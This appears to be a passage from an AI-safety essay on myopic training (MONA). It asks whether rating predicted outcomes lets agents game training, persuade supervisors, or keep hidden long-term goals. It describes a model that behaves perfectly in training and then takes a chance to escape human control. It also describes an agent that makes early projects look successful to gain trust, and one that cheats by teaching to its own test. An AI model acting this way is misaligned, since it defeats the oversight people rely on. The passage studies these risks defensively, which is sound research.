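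Byrnes argues that myopic training may not remove such goals. He accepts that it should penalize a model for giving up some approval now for a better future, but replies that this conflict may never come up in training. In ordinary situations, caring about the future helps the model get a good rating for its next step, so training reinforces the goal. The goal conflicts with getting approval only in unusual situations, such as when the model has a real chance to escape human control. If the model takes that chance, it is too late for training to correct it.

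MONA's success in unlearning a trick in the grid world doesn't show whether rewarding predicted results brings back the incentive to game training. The agent there cheated openly during training, so training could correct it. A model with a hidden long-term goal might behave perfectly in every training episode, which would leave nothing to correct.

Karnofsky suggested that goals which merely go along with the intended reward may be less of a problem when people rate steps than when they reward outcomes. Byrnes accepts that this could be true, but says it would only show that outcome rewards are even worse. Byrnes's argument applies mainly to models that plan a lot before each step. He isn't worried about a model that can plan only a little, but doubts that it could do much useful work.

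The incentive to game training depends partly on whether raters judge a step's soundness or its prospects. Carlsmith is concerned about ratings that deliberately track long-term results, so his concern applies much less to a rater who only checks whether an average is correct. Byrnes's argument covers more cases, because sound steps usually lead to better results, and so even ratings of soundness alone would have some connection to the real future. But that connection would be weaker, and a model could predict whether a rater will find an arithmetic error without thinking about what happens next year.

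No experiment has tested either argument on a model capable of scheming. Both arguments give reasons to think that a goal could arise, but neither shows how likely that is.

### When raters learn how earlier steps turned out

So far, each rating has depended only on what the supervisor knew before training began. In practice, supervisors hear how earlier projects went, and those results can affect their next set of ratings even if nobody changes an old reward.

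Suppose the supervisor of the literacy study rates the standard reading test 6 and the agent's own test 5. In one study, the agent happens to choose its own test and teaches the learners the exact words on it. Six months later the scores are excellent, and the supervisor decides the study was worth 9. If the supervisor moves the rating for agent-written tests halfway toward 9, it becomes 5 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 7. This is higher than the standard test's 6, so training will now favour the choice that made the cheating possible.

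Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the same kind of update when it passes credit back from a result to an earlier step. Here the update happens in the supervisor's mind, between training episodes. In the experiment with 13 moral dilemmas, people became more willing to break a rule after seeing that breaking it turned out well, so it wouldn't take many results to shift a supervisor's ratings.

The leak is slower and weaker than ordinary training. Each update takes six months, and the supervisor has to connect the good scores with the choice of test. The supervisor may also ask why the scores were so good and discover the cheating, whereas an automatic update involves no such check. The agent that chose the test got no reward for the later scores, so myopic training gave it no reason to plan for them. The danger comes from tricks that agents happen to use and supervisors then mistake for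 good practice.

An agent that already had long-term goals could exploit the leak by making its early projects look successful, so that supervisors would trust it with more important ones. Myopic training wouldn't reward this plan, but it might not prevent it.

It is hard to keep results from supervisors entirely, because a supervisor who never hears about them can't correct a mistaken forecast. Scoring raters on their forecasts, as the pilot's rating form allows, also teaches them what tends to produce a high measured result, including any tricks that do so.

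A developer could reduce the problem by having other people examine the results first and pass on only the lessons that hold up. In the literacy study, these reviewers could give the learners a standard test that the agent had never seen. If the learners did no better than usual, the supervisor would have no reason to raise the rating. As with the simulated purchases, learning about results is safest when the agent can't influence how people measure them.

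### How much of the advantage is left

The protection against cheating over several steps holds up best. Raters don't have to avoid forecasting, and the grid world suggests that the protection can work even when forecasts are explicit. But the forecasts must come from people's own understanding, and results the agent can manipulate must not feed back into the ratings through simulations, prediction markets or the supervisor's experience. The evidence comes from short tasks with known tricks, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any claim about how well people could rate a long research project.

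Rewarding predicted outcomes doesn't stop an agent from persuading its supervisor, except by limiting the agent to what it can achieve in one step. It is probably worse than rewarding soundness in this respect, because a supervisor can check an arithmetic error immediately but may have to trust the agent about what will happen in six months. Showing supervisors real or simulated results would help, but it could also reward the multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to prevent.

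The protection against scheming is the least certain. Myopic training doesn't reward a model for accepting a lower rating now to serve a later goal, even when raters forecast results. But it can't remove a goal that never lowers the model's ratings, and a model rated on forecasts of distant results has more reason to think about the distant future than one rated on whether its steps are sound. Developers therefore have more reason to ask raters about soundness if their main worry is scheming than if they only want to stop an agent from writing trivial tests.
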